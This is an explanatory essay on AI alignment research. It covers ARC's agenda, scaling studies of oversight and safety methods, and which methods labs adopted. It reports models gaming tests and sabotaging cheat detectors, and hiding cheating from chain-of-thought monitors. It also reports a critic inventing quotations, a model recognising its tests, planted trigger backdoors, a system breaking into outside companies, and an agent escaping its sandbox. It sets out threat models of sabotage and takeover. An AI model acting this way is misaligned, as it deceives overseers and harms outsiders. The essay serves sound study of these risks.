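| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

For the smallest network, the researchers worked out from the weights how it compares its two input numbers. They divided the possible inputs into regions, checked each region, and found that the network goes wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal. From this they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. This took a handful of calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

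They couldn't check the 432-parameter network this way, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the computation. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 internal units do, including two that together track the largest number so far. But they couldn't use this to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy that was competitive with sampling, and said doing so would be a major breakthrough. In August, Christiano confirmed that ARC still couldn't explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

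A frontier model can have trillions of parameters, tens of billions of times as many as the largest network ARC more or less understands. An automatic procedure could make this gap less of an obstacle, since it might handle a large network as readily as a small one, but ARC doesn't have one. In the June post, the researchers admit that they don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into advice, and say that continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag".

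Matolcsi was most worried about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and the reason can't be found in its weights. But if ARC accepts that as a brute fact, it might also have to accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as one, and that is what ARC wants to explain. At the time, ARC hoped to deal with this through its computing budget for explanations.

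Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer needs to limit explanations in this way. It now aims to explain everything the network computes, using an explanation about as large as the network, and to take only simple facts about the data as given. One such fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". A rule describing everything the model does when it behaves well would not qualify, because it would be about as complicated as the model. This answer is clearer than the old one, but Christiano acknowledges that it makes the plan more ambitious.

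### Preparing for a crisis

If existing methods break down, Christiano expects people to gain months or years to find new ones, not decades. He thinks a four-year delay to uncontrollable AI is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of severe risk. People would spend much of the time gained on immediate threats. AI systems would help with research, but their conceptual work might still be "slop", and people might struggle to understand an unfamiliar solution quickly enough to trust it. In a November lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano also said that an AI system resisting control could make it hard for the public to tell whether AI, a government or a technology company was causing the problem.

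In such conditions, people will mostly use ideas that already exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method requires 30 months of research, that AI doubles the speed of research once the crisis begins, and that a developer then needs four months to put the method into use. Starting from nothing takes

30/2 + 4 = 19 months

If researchers have already done 20 of the 30 months of work, finishing takes

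10/2 + 4 = 9 months

If people have gained a year, only the method with a head start will be ready by the end of it. Faster AI research reduces the advantage of preparing, but it would have to be almost four times as fast as today's for a method started from nothing to be ready in time.

Christiano wouldn't bet on people learning much by waiting to see how current methods fail. He sees no conceptual difference between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) to earn reward and a more capable model that tries to take over a government. He directly disagrees with Barak, who expects many rounds of experiments to keep improving alignment.

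### If AI is built differently

A method prepared in advance could turn out to suit the wrong kind of system, as happened to MIRI when the most capable AI came from the messy approach. Christiano made a better guess in 2016, before the transformer architecture behind today's language models existed. He suggested that a large neural network with mechanisms for memory and attention, trained partly by reinforcement learning, might reach human level. He considers this a good description of AI in 2026 and expects the remaining changes before superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past decade.

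That is one successful forecast, and Christiano himself judged it successful. AI research is also speeding up, so ten years' worth of changes may now take less time. Readers of *Returning to ARC* asked whether the plan would cover models that keep learning after release, or many agents interacting over long periods. ARC's estimators also need work for each new type of network, and in June 2026 the researchers had yet to extend their best result from simple networks to transformers.

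In his reply to Matolcsi, Christiano described ARC's agenda as a way to align AI "in the current paradigm", with no guarantee about systems that an aligned AI might later build. ARC would try to help AI systems that do research the same way it helps human researchers, by giving them techniques they can use. If those systems then changed how AI works, somebody would have to adapt the techniques again.

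### If developers have no time for it

Even the right method might be too unfamiliar to use in time. In the calculation above, if the developer needed eight months to adopt the method instead of four, finishing would take 13 months, which is too long. Such a delay is more likely in the crisis Christiano describes. If people have too little attention to invent a new method, they may also have too little to understand one that a small nonprofit has been developing on its own.

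MIRI's strategy update includes a dissent from one of its researchers, Lisa Thiergart, who expected more short-term impact from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from seeking regulation. She also wanted technical work that could support safety standards. Such work would give developers some familiarity with a method before they needed it.

Christiano has unusual access to at least one developer because he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). This lets him make people aware of ARC's ideas, though it doesn't give the company's engineers experience of using them. Constantin also reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks would take months, possibly six to 12. A pause like that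 would give researchers more time to prepare.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November, Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. The June post says that ARC won't be able "for years" to test its techniques for choosing what to align a model to. In the fastest scenarios, then, ARC's method won't be ready, and Christiano's remaining hope is that AI systems find a solution themselves. ARC's unfinished work might still give those systems a better place to start.

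Even if the research were complete, a developer facing a crisis probably couldn't apply the method to a model it had already trained, because ARC expects to need a record of structures as they form. The developer would have to train another model unless it had been using the method all along, while its existing safeguards still seemed to be working.

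## Do methods that work on today's models keep working on stronger ones?

Existing safeguards can seem to work right up to the level of capability at which they fail. Researchers can't test them on models that don't exist yet, but they can apply one method to increasingly large models, or have a weak model supervise a strong one, and see how the results change. They usually pick tasks with known answers so they can tell when the method fails.

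### How far developers can push a reward model

In RLHF, the reward model only approximates what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much a language model can be trained against that approximation before the results get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 labels from the large one, then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

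They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning. To measure how far the resulting behaviour had moved from the starting model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as they differ more. Writing *d* for the square root of this divergence, they found that the true reward followed

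best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

Roughly, *a* reflects how much the true reward gains from optimisation at first, and *b* how quickly the reward model's errors take over.

Take *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1 in the first formula. The true reward climbs to 2.5 at *d* = 5 and then falls, and by *d* = 10 the whole gain has gone. Beyond that point, people would have been better off with the original model. Meanwhile, the imperfect reward model's own score keeps rising. (I chose these numbers for easy arithmetic. Best-of-*n* sampling would need about 200 billion answers to reach *d* = 5, while Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, which is *d* ≈ 3.2.)

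Larger reward models reduced *b*, and the decrease was smooth enough for the team to predict how high the true reward would peak. If *b* halves to 0.05, the peak moves from *d* = 5 to *d* = 10 and doubles in height. Developers can then optimise for longer, but the true reward still falls eventually.

A stronger language model might also exploit the same reward model faster. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that their true rewards peaked at almost the same divergence. This is encouraging, but they tested only two sizes. They also warned that their formulas might stop holding once models could actively manipulate the reward model, which theirs were too weak to do. Four years later, a Google model in Kenton and colleagues' experiment came close to doing this when it learned to impersonate its judge.

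Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. Some newer methods train a model directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

More feedback helps, but less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of the people and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. If *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the KL divergence, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

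√min(ln *M*, *K*)

When the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons, *M*, to its fourth power, such as from 1,000 to a trillion. The predicted dependence on *M* fitted the results well between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, even when noise had reversed a third of the labels. The experiment only involved selecting or reweighting answers that one fixed model had already written, so full reinforcement learning might behave differently. But the results suggest that collecting more of the same feedback is a poor way to keep up with more capable models.

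### Weak teachers and strong students

In those experiments, the judge standing in for people was larger than the reward models that learned from it. People overseeing superhuman AI would instead be weaker than the models learning from them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI created a version of this problem, which later became the test problem for Anthropic's automated researchers. The OpenAI team trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

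Nearly all the students outperformed their teachers, and so recovered part of the gap to a student trained on correct answers.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by simple training | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close | Falls |
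| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays poor |

The bottom row is the most worrying, because reward models predict preferences. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Simple changes could also help a great deal. One change to training rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it did slightly worse than simple training when the student was small, so a team that tried it only on small models would probably have dropped it. On chess, it helped to use a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, but no single method worked on every task.

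Both results depend on what the student already knows. GPT-4 had learned a lot about language from its pretraining, so a weak teacher only had to show it which knowledge to use. A superhuman model might not have as clear an idea of what its overseers would want if they understood its work. People's mistakes may also be more systematic than a small model's, and a student could learn those mistakes as if they were part of the task.

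Whether weak supervision is enough depends on more than a model's size. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with very little data, with noisy rewards, and with substitute rewards that needed no correct answers. Models that generalised improved gradually, while those whose training reward quickly reached its maximum had mostly memorised. The best predictor of whether a model would generalise was whether its written reasoning supported its answers before reinforcement learning began. A 3-billion-parameter model that had failed in all three settings succeeded in all of them after extra pretraining and fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning.

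### Oversight across a gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how the chance of successful oversight falls as the overseen system pulls ahead. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the opponent leads by *D* points, the overseer's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

so a 400-point deficit leaves it with a 1 in 11 chance. Each model had a general rating, based on people's votes between chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for its play as overseer and as opponent in four games. In Mafia, a group has to identify a hidden enemy. In debate, a judge has to pick the right side. Another game was about finding hidden faults in code, and in the last, which the team called Wargames, a monitor tried to stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model.

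For a system 400 general points above the overseer, the estimated success rates were 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% on code and 9.4% in Wargames. The debate rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

All four figures are calculations from fitted lines, and they assume that the overseer can work in steps, with each approved system overseeing a stronger one. Suppose a task favours the overseer by 400 points, but the system it oversees is 400 points more capable. The two cancel out, and the overseer wins half the time. If it instead approves a system 200 points above itself, which then oversees the final one, each overseer is effectively 200 points ahead and wins with probability 0.76. The chance that both win is

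0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.58

With four steps, the chance drops back to 52%, because there are more opportunities to fail. Overseeing in steps can help when the task already favours the overseer, but when the task doesn't favour the overseer at all, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

Engels and colleagues also compared how much each side gained from being more capable. The overseer gained more in debate, Mafia and Wargames. The attacker gained more on code, mainly because stronger models wrote more working programs, not because they hid the faults better. Researchers might therefore choose forms of oversight in which capability helps the overseer more. However, the opponents were only playing a part as instructed, and the team thinks acting out an escape is very different from carrying one out.

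Later experiments on debate show that its success depends on how the judge behaves as well as on the gap in ability between critic and judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate beat a simpler protocol in the three most capable of five pairings of models. For debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairings, debate made no difference, and judges checked far less once a critic joined.

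When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic learned to bluff, for example by inventing quotations from the solver. Even when the solver could rebut the critic, the weakened judge got worse during training about as fast as the normal judge did without a rebuttal, and it started from a lower level.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives more reason for hope about human judges than about the models that usually stand in for them. But its experiments used the same debater throughout and widened the capability gap between debater and judge only by changing the judge. They can show what happens when judges are weaker, but a debater more capable than today's might also argue in ways that no current debater can.

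### Training with a lie detector

One way to help a weak judge is to give it information from inside the model. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a study from FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) did this with five Llama models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and six smaller Qwen models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to tell truthful answers from deceptive ones. When preparing data for RLHF, they sent any answer the classifier flagged to a reliable, expensive labeller and the rest to a cheap one that was easily fooled.

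The simulated cheap labeller preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time, and the simulated expensive one about 12%. A lie that escaped the detector was therefore likely to be rewarded, and training could teach the model to tell more lies like it. This is why a detector that catches 99% of the lies in the training data can still leave a model that often lies without being caught.

Larger models did better. With detectors set to catch 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. Larger models could have done worse, because they could also be better at learning the cheap labeller's weaknesses. With less sensitive detectors, larger reward models did learn those weaknesses better, but the larger models had started reinforcement learning less deceptive, which made up for it.

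The trend was robust only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and the team ran few experiments at the largest size. At 14%, about one answer in seven was still an undetected lie. The lies were also fairly easy to detect, since they always contradicted something in the conversation.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found a bigger practical problem when the detector's training data didn't match the data used to train the model. When the data matched, a detector set to catch 90% of lies wrongly flagged 1.9% of a Qwen model's honest answers. Detectors trained on a different dataset wrongly flagged 43–67%. Out of 100,000 honest answers, the expensive labeller would have to read at least 43,000 instead of 1,900. Detectors did better on Llama models, wrongly flagging 3.7–14% of honest answers with two other datasets, compared with 0.3% when the data matched. But when the team trained an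 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its own answers, a detector trained on other models' writing flagged more than half of the honest ones at high sensitivity.

So this method becomes more effective as models get larger, under the conditions it was designed for. Using it on a new model also requires someone to collect suitable examples of lies for that model, which could be hard if people can't tell which of its answers are lies.

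### Trends that differ between risks

A method can keep up with one kind of misbehaviour and fall behind another. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, treats each risk separately and measures the effort needed to bring a model up to a fixed standard of safety. If *N* is the size of the model, the effort is

*B* = *a* *N*^*α*

When *α* is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model, so a safety budget proportional to the model's size will be enough, but such a budget will eventually fall short if *α* is above 1. Canale estimated *α* for several risks in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and, using data released by another team, for attacks on much smaller text classifiers.

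| What the training corrects | Estimated *α* | Effort for a model 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.8 times |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 9 times |
| Vulnerability to attacks (small classifiers) | 0.60 | 16 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 60 times |

The estimate for sycophancy is too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1. For the first two risks, the effort grew faster among the larger models than among the smaller ones, with exponents approaching 1 at the top of the range. This is a reason for caution, because results from small models can be misleading when one risk combines several problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the effort is 99*N*^0.5 + *N*^1.5, with *N* = 1 for the smallest model. A researcher studying models near that size would estimate an exponent of 0.51. At 10,000 times the size, the second term dominates and the exponent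 is 1.49.

Canale also planted a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. Training removed it within 256 examples when the trainer knew the trigger. General safety training that didn't target the trigger failed at four of the five sizes. This difference may matter more than any of the exponents, because developers won't know the trigger for a fault they haven't discovered.

These were small experiments with multiple-choice tests, and Canale doesn't claim that the results hold for frontier models. But the results fit a wider pattern of mixed findings. In one Qwen model that reads images, reliance on shortcuts in question wording was 27.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version and 4.7% in the 72-billion-parameter version, while a visual form of sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

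The training recipe can also change whether models become less safe as they grow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version that presents the examples in stages. On unfamiliar prompts, the staged version reduced harmful responses by 1.6 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 13 points in a 4-billion one and 29 points in an 8-billion one. The staged version's rate of harmful responses stayed between 2% and 8%, while the standard method became much less safe as the model grew. There was only one run at each size, but a developer who tested only the smallest model would have seen little reason to switch.

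### Models designed to be interpretable

Interpretability researchers usually study networks after training, and many expect this to become harder as networks grow. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that models designed to be interpretable become easier to interpret as they grow. Guide Labs sells such models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The company labels its training text with more than 33,000 concepts that people understand. It also adds a module between the main network and its output. This module splits the model's internal state into known concepts, concepts the model learned on its own, and a remainder. Each part's contribution to the model's prediction can then be calculated exactly.

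Guide Labs trained models across three orders of magnitude of compute and measured four things: how accurately the module detected the labelled concepts, how well it kept known and discovered concepts apart, how much of each prediction passed through concepts, and how closely the learned concepts matched their human labels. All four improved with more compute. The company then checked its forecasts against a model with 8 billion parameters. Three measures were close to the forecast, and the fourth was better than forecast.

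More parameters mainly helped with detecting and separating concepts, while more data mainly brought the concepts closer to their labels. Total compute alone explained 49–75% of the variation between models, while parameters and data as separate factors explained 62–94%. This is useful for planning because two models trained with the same amount of compute could differ considerably in how interpretable they are.

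I think this is encouraging evidence that interpretability doesn't have to get worse with size. But the four measures describe how well the module works, not whether someone could use it to spot a dangerous plan. A more capable model may also rely more on concepts it discovered itself, which have no human labels. Because the method changes how a model is trained from the start, it can't be added to an existing frontier model.

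### Has the hard part begun?

Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, argues that the good behaviour of current models is little evidence about the hardest part of alignment. It accepts that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but points out that people can still check what these models do. For example, when a model has picked up a bad character from its training, its behaviour has been obviously bad.

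Hubinger expects this to change as models become more capable than their overseers, and as developers train them on long tasks that reward gaining resources and influence. A model with goals of its own might then behave well in training to keep those goals, and training on results couldn't correct them. Hubinger gives each of these scenarios less than a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the argument is only that we lack evidence that today's methods will keep working.

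Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Leike agrees with Hubinger about the missing evidence. It also reports that Dalrymple has found current models more aligned than he expected but still puts the existential risk from AI at 5% or more.

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, agarriga argues for a more optimistic view that gives more weight to what has already happened. In agarriga's view, developers are basically succeeding at getting AI to do what people intend. The models have turned out to be nice and rather naive, whereas the older theory was that heavily optimising an imperfect goal would produce systems that valued the wrong things. agarriga isn't fully convinced but has become more convinced over time.

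One reader of Hubinger's essay similarly argued that AI developers can learn from failures and build better models, as engineers do after a bridge falls, as long as no single model is powerful enough to take over. The reader added that each aligned model can help align the next, which will be only slightly more capable. Hubinger replied that a misaligned model wouldn't need to take over by itself. It could sabotage safety research and help build a successor that shared its goals, and that successor could then take over.

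They also disagreed about how much harder each step will be. Hubinger thought that exponential progress would make the gap between successive models grow. Another reader, who had worked on a capability index for Epoch AI, answered that this depends on the units. On scales that work like Elo ratings, capabilities had been rising roughly linearly, so the gap between successive models wasn't growing. In the earlier example of oversight in steps, widening the gap from 400 to 600 points would cut the chance of success from 58% to 44%, even with the best number of steps.

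Neither side can settle this by extending the trends from today's experiments. Researchers can hide the right answers from a weak judge and test how well it judges without them, which makes these studies more relevant than Hubinger's argument might suggest. But the researchers still know the answers and use them to decide which methods to keep, which would be impossible for work that no person can check. Developers were also some way from relying on one model to align the next. Hubinger said that Anthropic still depended heavily on people reviewing its models' behaviour to catch problems.

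## Which safety methods have changed how leading models are built?

Researchers can test how a method performs on larger models without any company using it. Most evidence of which methods companies use comes from their own papers and system cards, the documents they publish with new models to describe training and tests. Companies keep many details of training secret and may say more about methods that make them look good. Their documents also can't show what a company would have done if safety researchers had never worked on a method. We can only estimate that from who else was working on similar methods and who stood to gain from them.

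### RLHF

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems towards goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a game-playing agent or a simulated robot, asked which clip was closer to the goal, and trained the system on the answers, a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

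OpenAI researchers then applied the technique to language models. They used it to change the style of GPT-2's writing in 2019 and to improve a model's summaries in 2020. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers building on its language models, and it trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year. By July 2023, about six years after researchers had used it to teach backflips, the technique was a normal part of building a chatbot, and Meta had used more than a million human comparisons to train Llama 2.

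Developers would probably have arrived at something like RLHF without safety researchers, though later. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give RLHF as an example of a safety technique that also makes models more useful, so companies had a commercial reason to want it. Academics had trained agents from human feedback before 2017. In 2021, a team at Google taught a language model to follow instructions by training it on existing datasets reworded as instructions, aiming to improve its performance on unfamiliar tasks rather than its safety.

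By 2022, a company that wanted to sell a chatbot had a strong motive to develop RLHF and several of the pieces it needed to do so. Safety researchers may have brought RLHF forward by a few years. That would be a large effect on the history of AI, but smaller than that of a method nobody else would have developed.

### Written specifications

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in December 2022. A model wrote an answer, criticised it against a principle from a written list, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge used the same principles to choose the less harmful of two answers, while people still rated answers for helpfulness.

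Anthropic used this method for its first Claude models in 2023 and published their constitution that May. The constitution drew on sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. OpenAI published its first Model Spec a year later and at first used it mainly to guide its researchers and the people rating answers. By December 2024, OpenAI was using deliberative alignment to train its o1 reasoning models on the text of its safety rules.

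In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour it prescribes. Claude models use the document to produce training examples and rank possible answers, so changing it can directly change the next model.

It is harder to tell how much of this depended on safety research. Anyone who pays thousands of people to rate answers has to give them instructions, and having an AI apply those instructions is cheaper. OpenAI's specification came partly from such instructions. It therefore seems very likely that companies would have written some kind of rulebook even without safety research, but they could easily have kept it internal.

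Anthropic's example may also have encouraged OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies adopt one another's published safety techniques and compete for staff who care about responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This account of how methods spread is plausible, but Amodei has an obvious interest in its being true. Such influence would also be hard to distinguish from two companies independently solving the same problem a year apart.

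### Prompts that permit cheating

Inoculation prompting is much newer. Two teams of researchers described it in October 2025, and in November Anthropic reported testing it on the kind of coding tasks used to train Claude.

The researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat on these tasks, such as making a program exit before the tests could fail. The model then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. In 12% of trials, it tried to weaken code that the researchers were supposedly writing to detect cheating.

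One explanation is that in the text a model learns from, people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. When training rewards the model for cheating, it may become untrustworthy in those ways too. Inoculation prompting breaks this association by telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. In Anthropic's experiment, changing one line of the prompt reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated on almost every task.

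Anthropic said that it had begun using inoculation prompting to train Claude. This is probably the best example here of safety research changing a production model when commercial pressure alone might not have. The technique limits a side effect of cheating that safety researchers found because they were looking for it. It doesn't stop the cheating itself, which companies already want to prevent because customers complain when a program passes its tests without working.

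Developers could also try the change without hiring raters, buying more chips or making the model perform worse. That makes its quick adoption less surprising, but it also means we can't tell from this case whether Anthropic would have spent much more or accepted much worse performance for the same benefit. It is also less clear whether other developers train their models this way.

### Keeping reasoning readable

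Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. If this reasoning reflects what the model is doing, a monitor can read it and catch a plan to cheat before the model acts. In experiments published in March 2025, OpenAI found that a monitor reading a model's reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only its actions. When OpenAI then penalised the model for thoughts about cheating, this helped at first, but with enough training the model learned to cheat without writing about it.

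The resulting safety method is mostly to avoid rewarding or punishing a model's reasoning, so that training is less likely to teach the model to disguise it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it had already said that it didn't want to train the chain of thought to comply with its policies. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

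The models' reasoning was readable because they had learned from human writing, so safety researchers didn't have to arrange that. Developers did choose to keep the reasoning free of direct training, and safety was at least an important reason. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to lie in their reasoning, according to Fortune (2026). Research from Anthropic and others has found that a chain of thought doesn't always accurately describe a model's motives, according to the same report.

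Nobody outside the company can easily check how strictly it follows this rule. But the rule matters in practice because OpenAI's automated investigators examine a model's reasoning, when it is available, to review suspicious activity.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

Interpretability researchers have worked extensively on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a model's internal activity using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people understand, such as a city or a suspicion of being tested.

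In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing these features on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. No single feature was good enough. A combination of about 20 worked on prompts like those it was trained on but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, while a linear probe did almost perfectly on both. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it didn't rule out other uses.

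A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. If *h* is the list of numbers that describes a model's internal activity at some point, the probe calculates

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

and raises a flag if the score is above a threshold. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. If *h* contains 10,000 numbers, the probe needs about 10,000 multiplications for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A separate monitoring model with 10 billion parameters would need roughly a million times as many.

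Probes are now used in production. Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that its research had informed probes that screen for misuse in the Gemini models it serves to users. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI uses classifiers to check its models' internal activity at every token the models produce, across a wide range of its internal work in which models use tools. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators. They may be more complicated than a linear probe, but they do the same kind of job.

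Sparse autoencoders have had some influence on testing. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers used them to find features related to suspicion that a situation was artificial. When they suppressed these features, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, so its good results had depended partly on recognising the tests. A probe might have missed this, because someone has to decide in advance what a probe should look for. The finding affected how far Anthropic could trust its tests more than how it built the model.

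### Debate and amplification

OpenAI researchers proposed debate and amplification in 2018, only a year after the backflip experiment. Delaney and colleagues wrote in 2024 that both were still too undeveloped to help with deployed systems. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiments in 2026 brought debate closer to the way companies train models, but there is no public evidence that anyone trains a production model with it.

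Parts of debate and amplification have reached developers in other forms. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT, and found that people reviewing code with its help did better than people without it 60% of the time. The company said it had begun to integrate such critics into its process for collecting human ratings. This resembles a one-sided debate, since a model points out flaws and a person judges, but no second model defends the code. Constitutional AI resembles a single round of amplification, since a model uses extra computation to improve an answer and is then trained to give the better answer straight away.

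It is unclear how much debate and amplification contributed to this. Some of the same people worked on both the old proposals and the newer tools, so the ideas very likely had some effect. But asking a model to check its work is an obvious thing to try, and if developers had adopted only the obvious parts, the original research would have contributed very little.

### What developers gave up in 2026

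All the adopted methods described so far took few resources or improved the product, so until recently it was unclear whether developers would make a serious sacrifice for safety. In 2026, several developers called for a slowdown, and two went further.

In July, an OpenAI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into the computers of outside companies, including Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's slowdown, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, to the breach and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework.

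OpenAI used some of the time to build better monitoring. Staff must now pause the training run or test unless they establish within 30 minutes of an alert that it is a false alarm. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives an idea of the cost. Even if a safeguard added 20% to all of a developer's computing costs, prices falling 13-fold a year would offset the increase in about 26 days. That delay would be noticeable but manageable for a company whose lead is measured in months.

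The monitoring soon led to a second pause. On September 20, an AI agent training on an information-lookup task found a gap in the filters around its sandbox and used it to reach a public chatbot. An alert went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an account of OpenAI's disclosure in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It decided never to restart the agent's run, because the model had tried to escape even though its training already penalised such behaviour.

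This pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. In that time, the company also held back a new version of its flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned that it might take unauthorised actions to finish them.

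Any company would have had to respond to the Hugging Face breach, because it harmed outsiders who would find out. The September escape was less serious, and without the monitor OpenAI might not have noticed it for some time. In that case, a safety method seems to have caused a leading developer to lose an entire training run. Politics may have affected how long the resulting pause lasted and how openly OpenAI discussed it, since AI executives were due at the White House the day after the company announced the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra.

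Anthropic was slower to accept a pause. In August, it argued that its safeguards were good enough to continue without one, and published a 186-page risk report in support. It then made temporary changes, moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, freezing some of its training environments and stopping non-essential training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

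In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He calls it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could set it back more than the delay.

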